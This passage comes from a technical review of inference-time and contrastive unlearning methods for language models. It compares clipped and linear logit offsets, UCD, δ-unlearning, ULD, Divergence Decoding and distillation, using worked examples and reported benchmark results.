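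*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem with a related formula. To improve a large model's prose, the method chooses words by the difference between that model's log-probability and that of a small model in the same family, because faults such as repetition are worse in the small model. In one sentence about Barack Obama's birth, the sensible continuation was "1961", but the token "NetMessage" had the largest difference, 10.6. The large model gave it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. With an offset strength of 5, a difference of that size would multiply a token's weight by more than 10²². Differences between a baseline model and its own reinforced version are probably much smaller, since the two start from the same parameters.

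Their remedy was a plausibility cut-off. Before making the comparison at each position, they kept only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most probable token. In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues similarly kept only the ordinary model's most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.9. The anti-expert version lost fluency even with this filter, so nonsensical low-probability tokens cannot fully explain the loss.

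A cut-off would remove the scrap of code from the example. A threshold of a tenth of 0.60 keeps "Ron", "Hermione" and "friends" but removes "students", and the linear target becomes 0.35, 0.003 and 0.65. But the rule fails when the baseline model is nearly certain. If "Ron" has a probability of 0.99, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so "Ron" is the only candidate left and remains the top token whatever the offset. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a confident large model is usually right. In unlearning, it would protect the tokens that the model has memorised best.

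### Suppressing without raising

Clipping deals with rare tokens in a simpler way, because no logit ever goes up. It too had a forerunner. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, had a model continue a text twice, once normally and once after a line such as "The following text contains a threat". Words that became more probable after that line were the suspect ones. If p is a word's normal probability and p′ its probability after the added line, the new weight is

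p · exp(−λ · ReLU(p′ − p))

Taking logarithms gives a clipped offset with strength λ. Unlike the unlearning formula, this offset compares plain probabilities, so a change from 0.001 to 0.01 counts for far less than one from 0.30 to 0.51, although the first is a tenfold increase.

Schick and colleagues chose the one-sided form to interfere as little as possible. They write that the probabilities of unsuspected words stay exactly the same, but this is true only of the weights before they are divided by their new total. The division raises the probability of every unsuspected word, which is why "Ron" rose from 0.60 to 0.83 in the example. This may be harmless in detoxification, because most alternatives to an insult are not insults. It is more serious when the main alternative to one memorised name is another memorised name.

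Schick and colleagues found that stronger suppression reduced undesirable text with only a modest loss in language modeling performance. On prompts chosen to provoke GPT-2, the average rate of six kinds of undesirable text fell from 39.4% to 28.8% with λ = 10, 20.8% with λ = 50 and 17.6% with λ = 100. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 17.6, 19.2 and 21.4 at the same settings. Human judges found the output at the highest setting no less fluent than the original. Schick and colleagues also kept every weight at or above a hundredth of its original value, because some had become so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

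For unlearning, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) compared the two forms directly in *UCD*. They fine-tuned one small model on the forget set and another on the retain set, then used the difference between them to adjust a larger model's predictions. The second small model is clean, meaning it has never seen the forget set. In a second test, they replaced the clean model with one that another method had already made to forget. The table gives the results on the MUSE news articles, where the aim is to match the retrained model.

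| | Recall of exact text | Facts from forget set | Privacy leakage | Facts from retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 1.1 | 46.2 |
| Linear, clean model | 20.5 | 36.4 | 9.6 | 43.9 |
| Clipped, clean model | 27.1 | 39.8 | −80.4 | 46.7 |
| Linear, substitute | 1.4 | 25.5 | 63.9 | 28.1 |
| Clipped, substitute | 3.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 | 39.3 |

When a clean model was available, the linear form came closer to retraining on forgetting, while the clipped form left clear traces of the articles. The linear form can raise the logits of tokens that the clean model prefers, which can move the target toward a particular prediction, whereas the clipped form can only lower logits. In an example from TOFU that asked for the name of an invented author born in Baku, the retrained model and the linear method gave the same wrong name, "Leyla Qasimova", and the clipped method gave a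 different wrong name.

With the substitute model, the ranking reversed. The linear form lowered the retain-set score to 28.1, from 34.3 for the substitute alone, while the clipped form raised it to 39.3. Suriyakumar and colleagues explain that such a pair provides much information about the forget set but little reliable information about the retain set. Pairing a baseline model with its reinforced version also involves no clean model, so the second test is more relevant to that case, and it supports Eldan and Russinovich's preference for clipping. The evidence is limited to one set of news articles. The paper also prints its clipped formula without α, so it is unclear whether the two forms ran at the same strength.

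### Raw logits or log-probabilities

Suppose we add a constant k to every reinforced logit, which leaves the reinforced model's predictions as they were. The linear target becomes

b − α(r + k − b) = b − α(r − b) − αk

Every token's logit moves by the same amount, αk, so the target probabilities don't change. In the clipped formula, k is inside the ReLU, where it can turn a loss into a gain or the reverse.

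In the four-token example, the differences between the two models' log-probabilities are −0.29 for "Ron", 0.53 for "Hermione", −0.88 for "friends" and −0.98 for "students". With α = 5 again, the table shows that adding a constant to these differences has a large effect on the clipped target, although the reinforced model's predictions are the same in every row.

| Constant added | Ron | Hermione | friends | students |
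|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.002 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

In the first row, no token appears to have gained, so the target is the baseline prediction and the student has nothing to learn. In the last row, every token appears to have gained, so the ReLU has no effect and the target is the linear one. The best-looking target comes from a constant of 0.85, which removes most of the probability from both names and still leaves "friends" more likely than "students". The constant sets how much a token must gain before the offset lowers it.

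When one compares raw logits, further training sets this threshold by accident. A raw logit is the log-probability plus the logarithm of the softmax sum, so

r − b = log(p_r / p_b) + (log S_r − log S_b)

where S_b and S_r are the two models' softmax sums, Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), at that position. The last bracket is the constant. It can differ at every position in the text, and since the training loss depends only on probabilities, nothing in the loss holds it steady. Eldan and Russinovich describe the tokens to spare as those "whose probabilities did not increase", but their formula subtracts logits, and a token's logit can rise while its probability falls. Wang and colleagues also use raw logits. Suriyakumar and colleagues write their formulas with log-probabilities.

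Log-probabilities make the clipped offset well defined. Because each model's probabilities sum to one, at least one token must have gained probability and at least one must have lost it, unless the two predictions are identical. However, *DUET* (2026), which trains a student to match a teacher's logits directly, notes that probabilities record only relative confidence and suggests that raw logits could carry finer information. That may help when the student copies the logits themselves. In the clipped offset, raw logits add only one number per position, which is noise unless it tracks knowledge of the forget set. A safer design would compare log-probabilities and then choose the threshold deliberately.

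### Tokens that are already almost certain

Log-probabilities have a drawback of their own, which matters most for well-memorised text. A probability cannot exceed 1. If the baseline model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.99, the largest possible gain in log-probability is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. With an offset strength of 5, the clipped formula can lower its logit by at most 0.05, and the target probability is then still 0.99 to two decimal places. Bringing it below one half would take an offset strength of about 457, even if the reinforced model were completely certain. (The prompt-based method of Gandikota and colleagues does use a strength of 500.)

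Li and colleagues found the same effect in contrastive decoding. Their models split the word "unicorn" into two tokens, and both the large and the small model gave the second token a probability close to 0.99 after seeing the first. The difference in log-probability was only 0.0006, lower than that of many bad continuations. Self-debiasing has the same limit, because a word at 0.99 can gain no more than 0.01 in probability. Even with λ = 100, its new probability would be 0.97.

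Raw logits have no such ceiling. Suppose further training raises the logit of "Ron" by 2.31 and leaves the others unchanged, so its probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The gain in log-probability is 0.009, and the clipped target hardly changes. The gain in raw logits is 2.31, which makes the offset 11.6 and lowers the target probability to about 0.001. The predictions would change in the same way if the logit of "Ron" stayed fixed and all the others fell by 2.31, but the raw-logit gain would then be zero and the target probability would stay at 0.99.

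The linear offset gives about 0.001 in both cases because shared shifts don't affect it. But it does this by raising every other token relative to "Ron", which brings back the problem of rare tokens.

In practice, the missing ceiling may not help much, because the gradient is small for a token already at 0.99 and further training does little to raise its probability. If training raises "Ron" only to 0.992 and the other logits don't change, the raw gain is 0.23 and the clipped target is 0.97. This example quantifies one of Eldan and Russinovich's explanations for why the comparison did so little without name replacement.

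Some methods avoid the limit by giving up the graded comparison. *SHRED* (2026) selects tokens to remove, sets their logits to minus infinity, and spreads their probability over the most likely remaining tokens in their original proportions. In the example, removing both names would leave "friends" with 0.60 and "students" with 0.40. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe a milder method by Dong and colleagues, which subtracts a fixed amount from the logits of key tokens such as names and nouns, whatever probability the model gave them. Subtracting 10 lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to below 0.005. Both methods need another way to choose the tokens, and neither uses the size of the gain to decide how much to lower each one. SHRED's target of exactly zero is also too low for a common name like Ron, which a model not trained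 on the books would sometimes predict.

### How strong the offset should be

The published strengths cover a wide range, partly because they multiply different things.

| Source | What is compared | Form | Offset strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Russinovich | Reinforced and baseline models | Clipped | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues, TOFU | Reinforced and baseline models | Clipped | 8 |
| Wang and colleagues, Harry Potter | Reinforced and baseline models | Clipped | 4 |
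| Suriyakumar and colleagues | Models tuned on forget and retain sets | Linear | 0.5 or 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, toxicity | Toxic and non-toxic models | Linear | 2 |
| Liu and colleagues, sentiment | Negative and positive models | Linear | 3.2 |

The same symbol can also mean different things in different papers. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that the contrastive decoding paper set α to 0.1, but in that paper α is the plausibility cut-off, not the strength of the contrast.

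A plausible explanation for the gap between a strength of 1 and one of 5 or 8 is that the model comparisons capture different amounts of learning. Suriyakumar and colleagues compare a model that has learned the forget set with one that has not, so the difference covers the whole effect of learning it. In the ideal case, a strength of exactly 1 recovers the retrained model. A reinforced model differs from the baseline only by what additional passes over the text contributed after most of the learning had already happened. This difference is much smaller, so it needs a larger multiplier to approximate the full effect.

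If the offset strength is too low, the model can still reproduce the text it was meant to forget. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on the MUSE news articles. Recall of the exact text was 57.0, 53.3, 26.9 and 20.5, against 21.0 for the retrained model. At 0.5, recall had fallen most of the way to the retrained model's level, but the privacy score was still −99.9, close to the worst possible value. It came near zero only at 1. The score on the retain set stayed between 42.6 and 45.7 at all four strengths. Because the largest value they tried gave the best result, the search does not show at what point the strength becomes too high.

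For the linear form, the four-token example gives an idea of what too much does.

| | Ron | Hermione | friends | students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, α = 1 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Linear, α = 5 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Linear, α = 8 | 0.03 | 0.00002 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Clipped, α = 1 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Clipped, α = 5 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Clipped, α = 8 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

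At a strength of 1, even the linear target makes "Ron" more likely than the baseline model did. As the strength grows, the linear target assigns a probability approaching 1 to whichever token lost the largest fraction of its probability, even if that token is unsuitable. The clipped target barely changes with greater strength once "Hermione" is close to zero, and its probability for "Ron" never exceeds 0.86.

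This may be why Wang and colleagues found that the clipped offset worked well over a wide range of strengths. They trained students to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, using strengths from 1 to 12. The best strengths were above 5, and all those from 4 to 12 beat the competing methods, none of which combined a forget quality above 0.1 with a utility score above 0.5. High strengths are still somewhat risky with raw logits, because an upward drift shared by all tokens makes every token appear to have gained, and the offset then multiplies small differences among ordinary words.

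The right strength also depends on how the reinforced model was trained, so a value from one recipe is only a starting point for another. Wang and colleagues used a strength of 8 for TOFU, where they trained the reinforced model for ten passes over the material, and 4 for Harry Potter, where they trained for one. TOFU needed the larger multiplier even though longer training might be expected to produce larger differences, perhaps because the TOFU model had already been through its question-answer pairs five times and had little left to learn from them.

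Finding a better value requires something to measure it against. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested four strengths and report the best one, judged by benchmarks that include a retrained model. A developer removing a real book has no such model. The developer can still measure recall of the text and scores on general tests, but recall can come close to the right level while the privacy test still detects the text almost perfectly, as happened at a strength of 0.5.

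## When the contrast matches a model that never read the text

Suriyakumar and colleagues proved for their method, Unlearning via Contrastive Decoding (UCD), that the linear offset recovers the retrained model's predictions exactly if the two models being compared meet one condition. A reinforced model and its baseline meet this condition only in some places. Several other methods therefore compare different pairs of models, and most of them adjust the predictions during generation instead of training a student. Qiu and colleagues classify such methods as inference-time unlearning because the original model's parameters do not change.

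### The recovery condition

Let b be the baseline model's log-probabilities at some position in the text, and let g be those of the retrained model, so that g is the generic prediction. Two auxiliary models supply the comparison. One has learned the forget set and gives the log-probabilities a₁. The other gives a₀ and, ideally, has never seen the forget set. The target is

b − α(a₁ − a₀)

The premise is that learning the forget set changes the auxiliary model in the same pattern as it changed the large one. For every token,

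a₁ − a₀ = m(b − g)

with a single positive number m for the whole vocabulary. Setting α to 1/m then gives

b − (1/m) · m(b − g) = g

If the auxiliary models are the baseline and retrained models themselves, m is 1 and the result is trivial. The result is useful when the auxiliary models are small enough to train with little compute and their preferences shift by, say, half as much as the large model's.

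The proportionality needs to hold only up to a constant shared by all tokens, because the softmax cancels it. The proof also allows m to differ between prompts, but developers use a single α for all prompts, which works only if m is the same for every prompt.

In the invented example about Harry Potter's two best friends, if the auxiliary models' preferences shift half as much as the large model's, m is 0.5 and the right offset strength is 2.

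| | Ron | Hermione | Sarah | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Retrained probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| b − g | 2.64 | 1.65 | −2.81 | −3.69 |
| a₁ − a₀ | 1.32 | 0.82 | −1.41 | −1.84 |
| Linear target, α = 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Clipped target, α = 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The proof does not cover the clipped offset. Clipping lowers the two names by the right amount but never raises "Sarah" or "a", so the names still have 71% of the probability between them, even with a perfect auxiliary pair. This probably explains why the clipped version of UCD, which Suriyakumar and colleagues call Unlearning via Contrastive Suppression, left clear traces of the MUSE news articles. It also removed less than the linear version on TOFU. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, the overlap with the correct answers on forget-set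 questions was 0.60 for the clipped version and 0.36 for the linear one. The clipped version did better on retain-set questions, with 0.78 against 0.54, although its scores varied widely between runs.

Exact proportionality is unlikely in practice, so Suriyakumar and colleagues add an approximate version. Consider the tokens that the baseline model favours at least as much as the retrained model does, and suppose that for all of them

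c₁ ≤ (a₁ − a₀) / (b − g) ≤ c₂

They then recommend an offset strength between 1/c₂ and 1/c₁, which should bring the target close to the retrained model. How close depends on how much the ratio varies across tokens. For a token with ratio ρ, an offset of strength α leaves a fraction 1 − αρ of the excess log-probability. With ratios between 0.5 and 1, a strength of 1 can leave half the excess, and a strength of 2 can remove twice as much as it should.

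The bounds also leave out the tokens that the retrained model prefers. An auxiliary pair could have the right ratio for both names but show almost no difference for ordinary words. The target would then look like the last row of the table. Suriyakumar and colleagues rightly present the argument as an initial intuition rather than a full explanation of their results.

### What a second exposure reveals about the first

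In the method of Eldan and Russinovich, the reinforced model takes the place of a₁ and the baseline model takes the place of a₀. With r for the reinforced model's log-probabilities, the recovery condition becomes

r − b = m(b − g)

The contrast therefore matches a model that never read the text only if further training on the forget set repeats, on a smaller scale, the changes from the original training on it. An offset strength of 5 is right only if the further training moved every log-probability a fifth as far as the original training did. Both models were trained on the text, so comparing them gives no direct evidence about g, only a linear extrapolation from their outputs.

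Influence functions, a tool from statistics, offer some support for this kind of extrapolation. They estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) explains that removing one of n examples is the same as changing its weight by −1/n, so reversing the effect of added weight gives an estimate of the effect of removal. A reinforced model applies this idea crudely, because further training gives the forget set more weight and the offset reverses the result. The approximation is reliable for small changes, but a forget set may contain thousands of related passages.

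Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested influence functions on larger removals. They trained simple classifiers (regularised logistic regression) on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of examples for each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the effect of retraining without it. The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small.

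One reason is that similar examples carry the same information, so removing one changes a model little, while removing all of them changes it a lot. A well-known series of novels is a cluster of such examples, so comparing the baseline model with a reinforced one probably underestimates what the baseline learned from the books. This is another reason to expect offset strengths above 1.

But this is weak support for the recovery condition. Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which the pattern fails, and their correlations compare whole groups of data on one quantity at a time, while unlearning needs the right proportions between tokens. Influence is also harder to estimate for neural networks than for logistic regression. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that influence functions for neural networks often match retraining poorly but accurately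 estimate a different quantity.

The extrapolation should work best for material that the baseline model has only partly learned. For example, the retrained model might give two hypothetical tokens a probability of 0.05 each, while the baseline model has half-learned one and memorised the other. The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because the linear offset extrapolates log-odds directly when all the other tokens shift together.

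| | Half-learned token | Memorised token |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained probability | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Baseline probability | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Reinforced probability | 0.51 | 0.992 |
| Change in log-odds, first learning | 2.10 | 7.54 |
| Change in log-odds, further training | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Offset strength that recovers 0.05 | 2.4 | 34 |
| Probability at a strength of 5 | 0.005 | 0.97 |

No single strength suits both tokens. A strength of 5 makes the half-learned token ten times less likely than it is under the retrained model, but hardly affects the memorised one. With a famous text, the baseline model has probably memorised many tokens and half-learned many others.

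In other places, no positive multiplier makes r − b match b − g. If further training lowers "Ron" in favour of "Hermione", r − b has the wrong sign for "Ron". Further training also changes predictions that the books had hardly affected before, as when the reinforced model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, so r − b is large while b − g is close to zero. The original model was trained on the novels among a great deal of other text, and the reinforced model was then trained for three passes on little else, so the two rounds of training differ in kind as well as in size.

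A reinforced model therefore works best when the baseline model has learned the text incompletely and the further training is short and resembles the original training. It works worst on heavily memorised text, which is also the text that owners are most likely to want removed.

### Pairs with a clean member

UCD avoids the extrapolation because its two small models both start from a model that has never seen the forget set. One is then tuned on the forget set and the other on the retain set. In most experiments, the small models had 7 billion parameters and the large model had 13 billion.

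UCD nearly matched the retrained model on the MUSE news articles, with word-for-word recall of 20.5 and a privacy leakage score of 9.55. The best competing method, negative preference optimization with extra training on the retain set, reduced recall to 1.0 and had a privacy leakage score of 64.6, so it suppressed the articles far more than retraining would.

UCD also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, using 13-billion-parameter auxiliary models. On the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors, it raised the utility score to about 62%, compared with about 45% for the retrained model. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the gain to the better text that contrastive decoding tends to produce. Another cause may be that the informed auxiliary model has not seen the retain set, so subtracting its predictions and adding the clean model's also strengthens whatever the retain set taught. Whatever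 the cause, UCD is not reproducing the retrained model here, because its utility score is much higher.

*Divergence Decoding* addresses this mismatch for TOFU, where the retain set is about nine times as large as the forget set. It trains the informed auxiliary model on both sets and the clean one on only the retain set, so the forget set is the only difference in their training data. If the informed model had been trained on the forget set alone, the contrast would also have reflected its much smaller dataset and different course of training.

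All of this assumes that training data affects small models much as it affects large ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested that idea outside unlearning in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models of several sizes on ten different collections of text and recorded each model's loss on six test sets. The losses of the 57-million-parameter models correlated closely with those of the 760-million-parameter models, although the small models used 175 times less computation. On two multiple-choice tests, small models that did no better than random guessing still tracked the large ones.

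The agreement was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test factual question answering, and weakest there for the smallest models. That is discouraging for unlearning, which mostly concerns facts. Khaddaj and colleagues also measured losses, which depend on the probability of the correct text, whereas the recovery condition covers every token in the vocabulary, including the wrong answers a retrained model would give.

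*Divergence Decoding* provides more direct evidence, because its best offset strengths roughly follow the proof's prediction. If larger auxiliary models react more like the large model, m should move toward 1, and so should the best α. On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter large model, the best strength was 1.5 with 1-billion-parameter auxiliary models and 1.2 with 3-billion-parameter ones. On the MUSE news questions, it rose from 0.8 to 1.0 as the auxiliary models grew from 1.3 to 2.7 billion parameters.

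A poor choice of strength clearly lowered the privacy score, which rises as the model becomes harder to distinguish from a retrained one. With the smallest TOFU pair, the score was 0.95 at a strength of 1.5, but 0.53 at 1.0 and 0.73 at 2.0. The model's general usefulness was almost identical at all three strengths, so a developer could not have found the right one by testing usefulness alone.

The same paper offers a rank adjustment as an alternative to the linear offset. It takes the k tokens on which the predictions diverge most and sets their logits to minus infinity. The recovery proof does not apply because the adjustment ignores the size of each difference. For the privacy tests, the logits drop only to the k-th largest value in the original prediction, since a probability of zero would make the loss infinite.

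### Pairs without a clean member

δ-unlearning needs no clean model. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, start with two identical copies of a small model, so the difference between them is zero at first. They add this difference to the large model's logits, then train one copy until the combined prediction forgets. The large model and the other copy stay fixed. Any unlearning objective will do, including gradient ascent.

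Training adjusts the offset to the large model's own predictions, so the method does not rely on the small models happening to change in the right proportions. But the result depends on the training objective, and gradient ascent provides no information about what a retrained model would predict.

Huang and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter model with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models on TOFU. They tuned each method until its answers about the 10 forgotten authors overlapped with the correct answers roughly as much as a retrained model's did. The gradient-ascent version of their method then gave the correct answers an average probability of 15.2%, the same as the retrained model, while ordinary gradient ascent on the large model gave 3.4%. On the authors to be kept, their method's overlap score was 41.0, compared with 51.2 for ordinary gradient ascent and 95.8 for the retrained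 model. On real authors, their method scored higher than ordinary gradient ascent, 75.0 to 52.3.

The learned offset works only near the strength used in training, which was 1. For example, when asked about an invented author who writes about geology, the model still answered geology at a strength of 0.2, named mythology at 1, and produced gibberish at 5.

Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), the method in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, uses only one auxiliary model, called the assistant. Training teaches the assistant to remember the forget set and to give every token the same probability on the retain set. The target is the baseline model's logits minus α times the assistant's. When the assistant gives every token the same probability, the subtraction leaves the baseline model's probabilities unchanged.

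The assistant consists of the first 8 of the large model's 32 layers, the large model's output layer, and about 20 million new trainable parameters. Its training is easier to control than gradient ascent because both parts of the loss have a lower limit. The retain set also does not need to cover everything the large model should keep, since an assistant that has never learned a subject has little to subtract on that subject.

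Here a uniform distribution replaces the clean model in the recovery condition. The assistant should then capture what the large model learned from the forget set, but not the ordinary English the text is written in. Its training does not separate the two. For instance, when Harry introduces himself by name, a retrained model would also predict "Harry" from the earlier words, so the ideal offset is zero. An assistant that has memorised the sentence predicts "Harry" too, so the subtraction penalises the word unnecessarily.

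ULD's forget quality was 0.99 on the smallest TOFU task. It fell to 0.73 when the model had to forget 5% of the authors and to 0.48 at 10%, both still well above the threshold of 0.05. Utility stayed at the original model's 0.62, but that score doesn't capture all of the loss. Overlap with correct answers on retain-set questions fell from 98.2 before unlearning to 85.9 on the largest task.

Paraphrases were essential to these results. When the assistant was trained only on the original question-answer pairs, forget quality on the largest task was about 10⁻⁷. Adding reworded versions raised it to 0.51. The large model can produce the same fact in many wordings, so an offset learned from one wording covers only some of them. False versions of the facts were also added to the text where the assistant is trained to make flat predictions. This mainly protected the model's other knowledge, raising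 utility from 0.55 to 0.62.

The paper also tested ULD on the Harry Potter books, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model given extra training on 400 passages. Average accuracy on six general tests was almost unchanged, at 66.9%. After unlearning, the model's continuations of the passages had an overlap score of 4.6, compared with 17.0 before unlearning and 9.0 before the extra training. The model may have already known the books before the extra training, so 9.0 may not be the score of a model that never read them. But a score of about half that suggests the subtraction removed more than the extra training had added, as one would expect if it also penalises ordinary words.

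### A common test

*Divergence Decoding* includes the only broad comparison of these pairs, on the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors. A higher memorisation score means that the model reproduces less of the forget set. The original model scores 1.00 for utility. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores, so one low score lowers it sharply.

| Method | Overall | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility |
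|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Reinforced model | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
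| δ-unlearning | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The linear version matches retraining best, although the rank version has the highest overall score. The rank version scores higher because it suppresses the forget set more than retraining does, but this weakens privacy. Contrasting with a reinforced model preserves most of the model's usefulness, but it forgets too little and is easy to distinguish from retraining, as expected when the contrast lacks a clean model.

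ULD's result is hard to reconcile with its own paper, which reported unchanged utility. The two tests used different models and measures, and the later one penalises incoherent answers. ULD also depends strongly on paraphrased data, which could make it difficult to reproduce. All of these figures come from the paper that introduced the winning method, whose team searched over settings for the rival methods but had most reason to tune its own.

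The advantage was smaller on the MUSE news articles. Divergence Decoding beat the best existing methods only slightly on questions and did worse than some of them on word-for-word recall, where simple filters are effective. Even a table of three-word sequences, used in place of the small neural networks, worked well on some MUSE tests, but it failed almost completely on TOFU, whose questions share less wording with the training text.

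### Objections to using auxiliary models

The most serious practical objection is that a clean model may not exist. Suriyakumar and colleagues could use the MUSE news articles because the BBC published them after Llama 2's training data ended. They left out the Harry Potter task because they could not obtain a version of Llama 2 that was not trained on the books, and making one would have meant training from scratch. TOFU uses fictional authors, so every ordinary model is clean. The best results for clean pairs therefore come from text that researchers had only recently added to a model.

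A developer could use a substitute model that another method has already made to forget the text. On TOFU, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that this improved forgetting without reducing utility, but only if the substitute was already fairly good. A model damaged by gradient ascent did not help. A developer could also train a small clean model from scratch on filtered text, which would take far less compute than retraining the large one. Khaddaj and colleagues' results make this plausible, but for a famous book, the filter would have to catch quotations, summaries and fan discussions as well as the book itself.

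The offset also requires all the models to share a vocabulary, because it adjusts logits token by token. ULD avoids this problem by building its assistant from the large model. *Divergence Decoding* tests a translation step that turns each auxiliary token into text and looks for matching tokens in the large model's vocabulary. The paper describes auxiliary models from other families as close to the original pair, but on TOFU the best of them scored 0.59 overall, against 0.78 for the original pair with the linear offset. Those models also differ in their earlier training, so the vocabulary mismatch may not fully explain the lower score.

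The extra models also have to run for every token generated. If the large model has N parameters and each of the two auxiliary models has n, the added computation is about 2n/N, so two 1-billion-parameter models add 25% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model. The added delay can be proportionally much smaller, because the models can run at the same time on separate processors. *Divergence Decoding* measured a delay below 0.1% for most combinations. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the UCD experiments, preparing the offset took two modest graphics processors, but generating text took four large ones, while a conventionally unlearned model needs one large processor. Outsiders may also be unable to use the method because, as Huang and colleagues point out, commercial providers have begun to restrict access to full logits.

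The original weights still contain what the model was meant to forget, so anyone who has them can switch off the offset and get the baseline model back. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, object that ULD, UCD and δ-unlearning never produce an unlearned set of weights, so a provider has no auditable evidence of deletion in the parameters. Suriyakumar and colleagues themselves warn against presenting UCD as permanent deletion. Methods with an informed auxiliary model add to the problem because the developer must keep a second model trained specifically on the text that someone wanted erased.

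How much this matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants its chatbot to stop quoting a novel can keep the weights private and rely on the offset. A person with a legal right to erasure may reasonably expect more. Tiwary and colleagues' system partly shares this issue, because it drafts answers with the original model and rejects those that reveal too much, but it also includes a separate unlearned model that an auditor could examine.

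### Moving the offset into the weights

Distillation addresses the objections about both weights and inference compute. *Divergence Decoding* uses the frozen large model with its linear offset as the teacher, and trains a copy of the large model to match the teacher's predictions on the forget set. The developer can then delete the auxiliary models and the original.

The loss is

T² · KL(student ‖ teacher)

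where T is a temperature that divides both sets of logits before the softmax and so makes the probabilities more even. The best TOFU result used a temperature of 1.5. Putting the student first in the divergence means that the loss is largest where the student still gives a high probability to a token that the teacher considers very unlikely. A memorised name is exactly such a token. The loss includes no retain set, but the student still scored 0.95 for utility, probably because the teacher stays close to the baseline wherever the auxiliary models agree.

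The distilled model scored 0.73 overall. It was slightly less accurate than the teacher but still beat every conventional unlearning method in the comparison. It also matched the retrained model in a test that samples many answers to each question and checks whether any of them reveals the forgotten facts. Gradients measured throughout the network were largest in the middle layers, where earlier research had located factual associations, so the distillation does not merely adjust the last few layers. Large gradients show where training would change the weights most, but not whether the information is gone. Distillation was less dependable on MUSE, where good settings were harder to find.

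Whether distillation saves computation depends on how much the model will be used. If training makes e passes over a forget set of d tokens, it becomes cheaper than running the auxiliary models once the system has processed about

e · d · (3N / 2n + 1)

tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 1-billion-parameter auxiliary models and ten passes, that is 130 times the size of the forget set. A million-token forget set would reach the break-even point after 130 million tokens, which a popular chatbot would pass quickly and a small research project might never reach.

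## Comparing expert-primed and novice-primed predictions

A reinforced model requires extra training, and a clean model often does not exist. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2024 and published at NeurIPS in 2025, uses neither. It gets both sets of predictions by giving one unchanged model two different prompts.

ELM is meant to remove a model's knowledge of a whole subject, whichever training texts taught it, while Eldan and Russinovich wanted a model to behave as if it had never read certain books. The ELM paper therefore does not compare the edited model with a retrained one. It instead sets three goals: the model should show no knowledge of the subject (innocence), still write fluently when a prompt raises the subject (seamlessness), and keep its other abilities unchanged (specificity).

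### The model as its own classifier

A language model will probably assign a slightly higher probability to a passage that correctly names Harry Potter's two best friends after the line "You are an expert in Harry Potter" than after a line that introduces a novice. The difference between the two probabilities therefore carries information about how expert the passage is, and measuring it doesn't require training a classifier or asking the model to judge the passage.

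Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let X be a passage, c₋ the expert prompt and c₊ the novice prompt. (The signs mark what the method steers away from and toward.) For either prompt c,

P(c | X) = P(X | c) · P(c) / P(X)

The left side is the probability that the passage belongs with the prompt, which is a classifier's output. A language model cannot read this off directly, but it can compute P(X | c) by placing the prompt before the passage and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Dividing the novice version of the rule by the expert version removes P(X):

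P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X) = [P(X | c₊) / P(X | c₋)] · [P(c₊) / P(c₋)]

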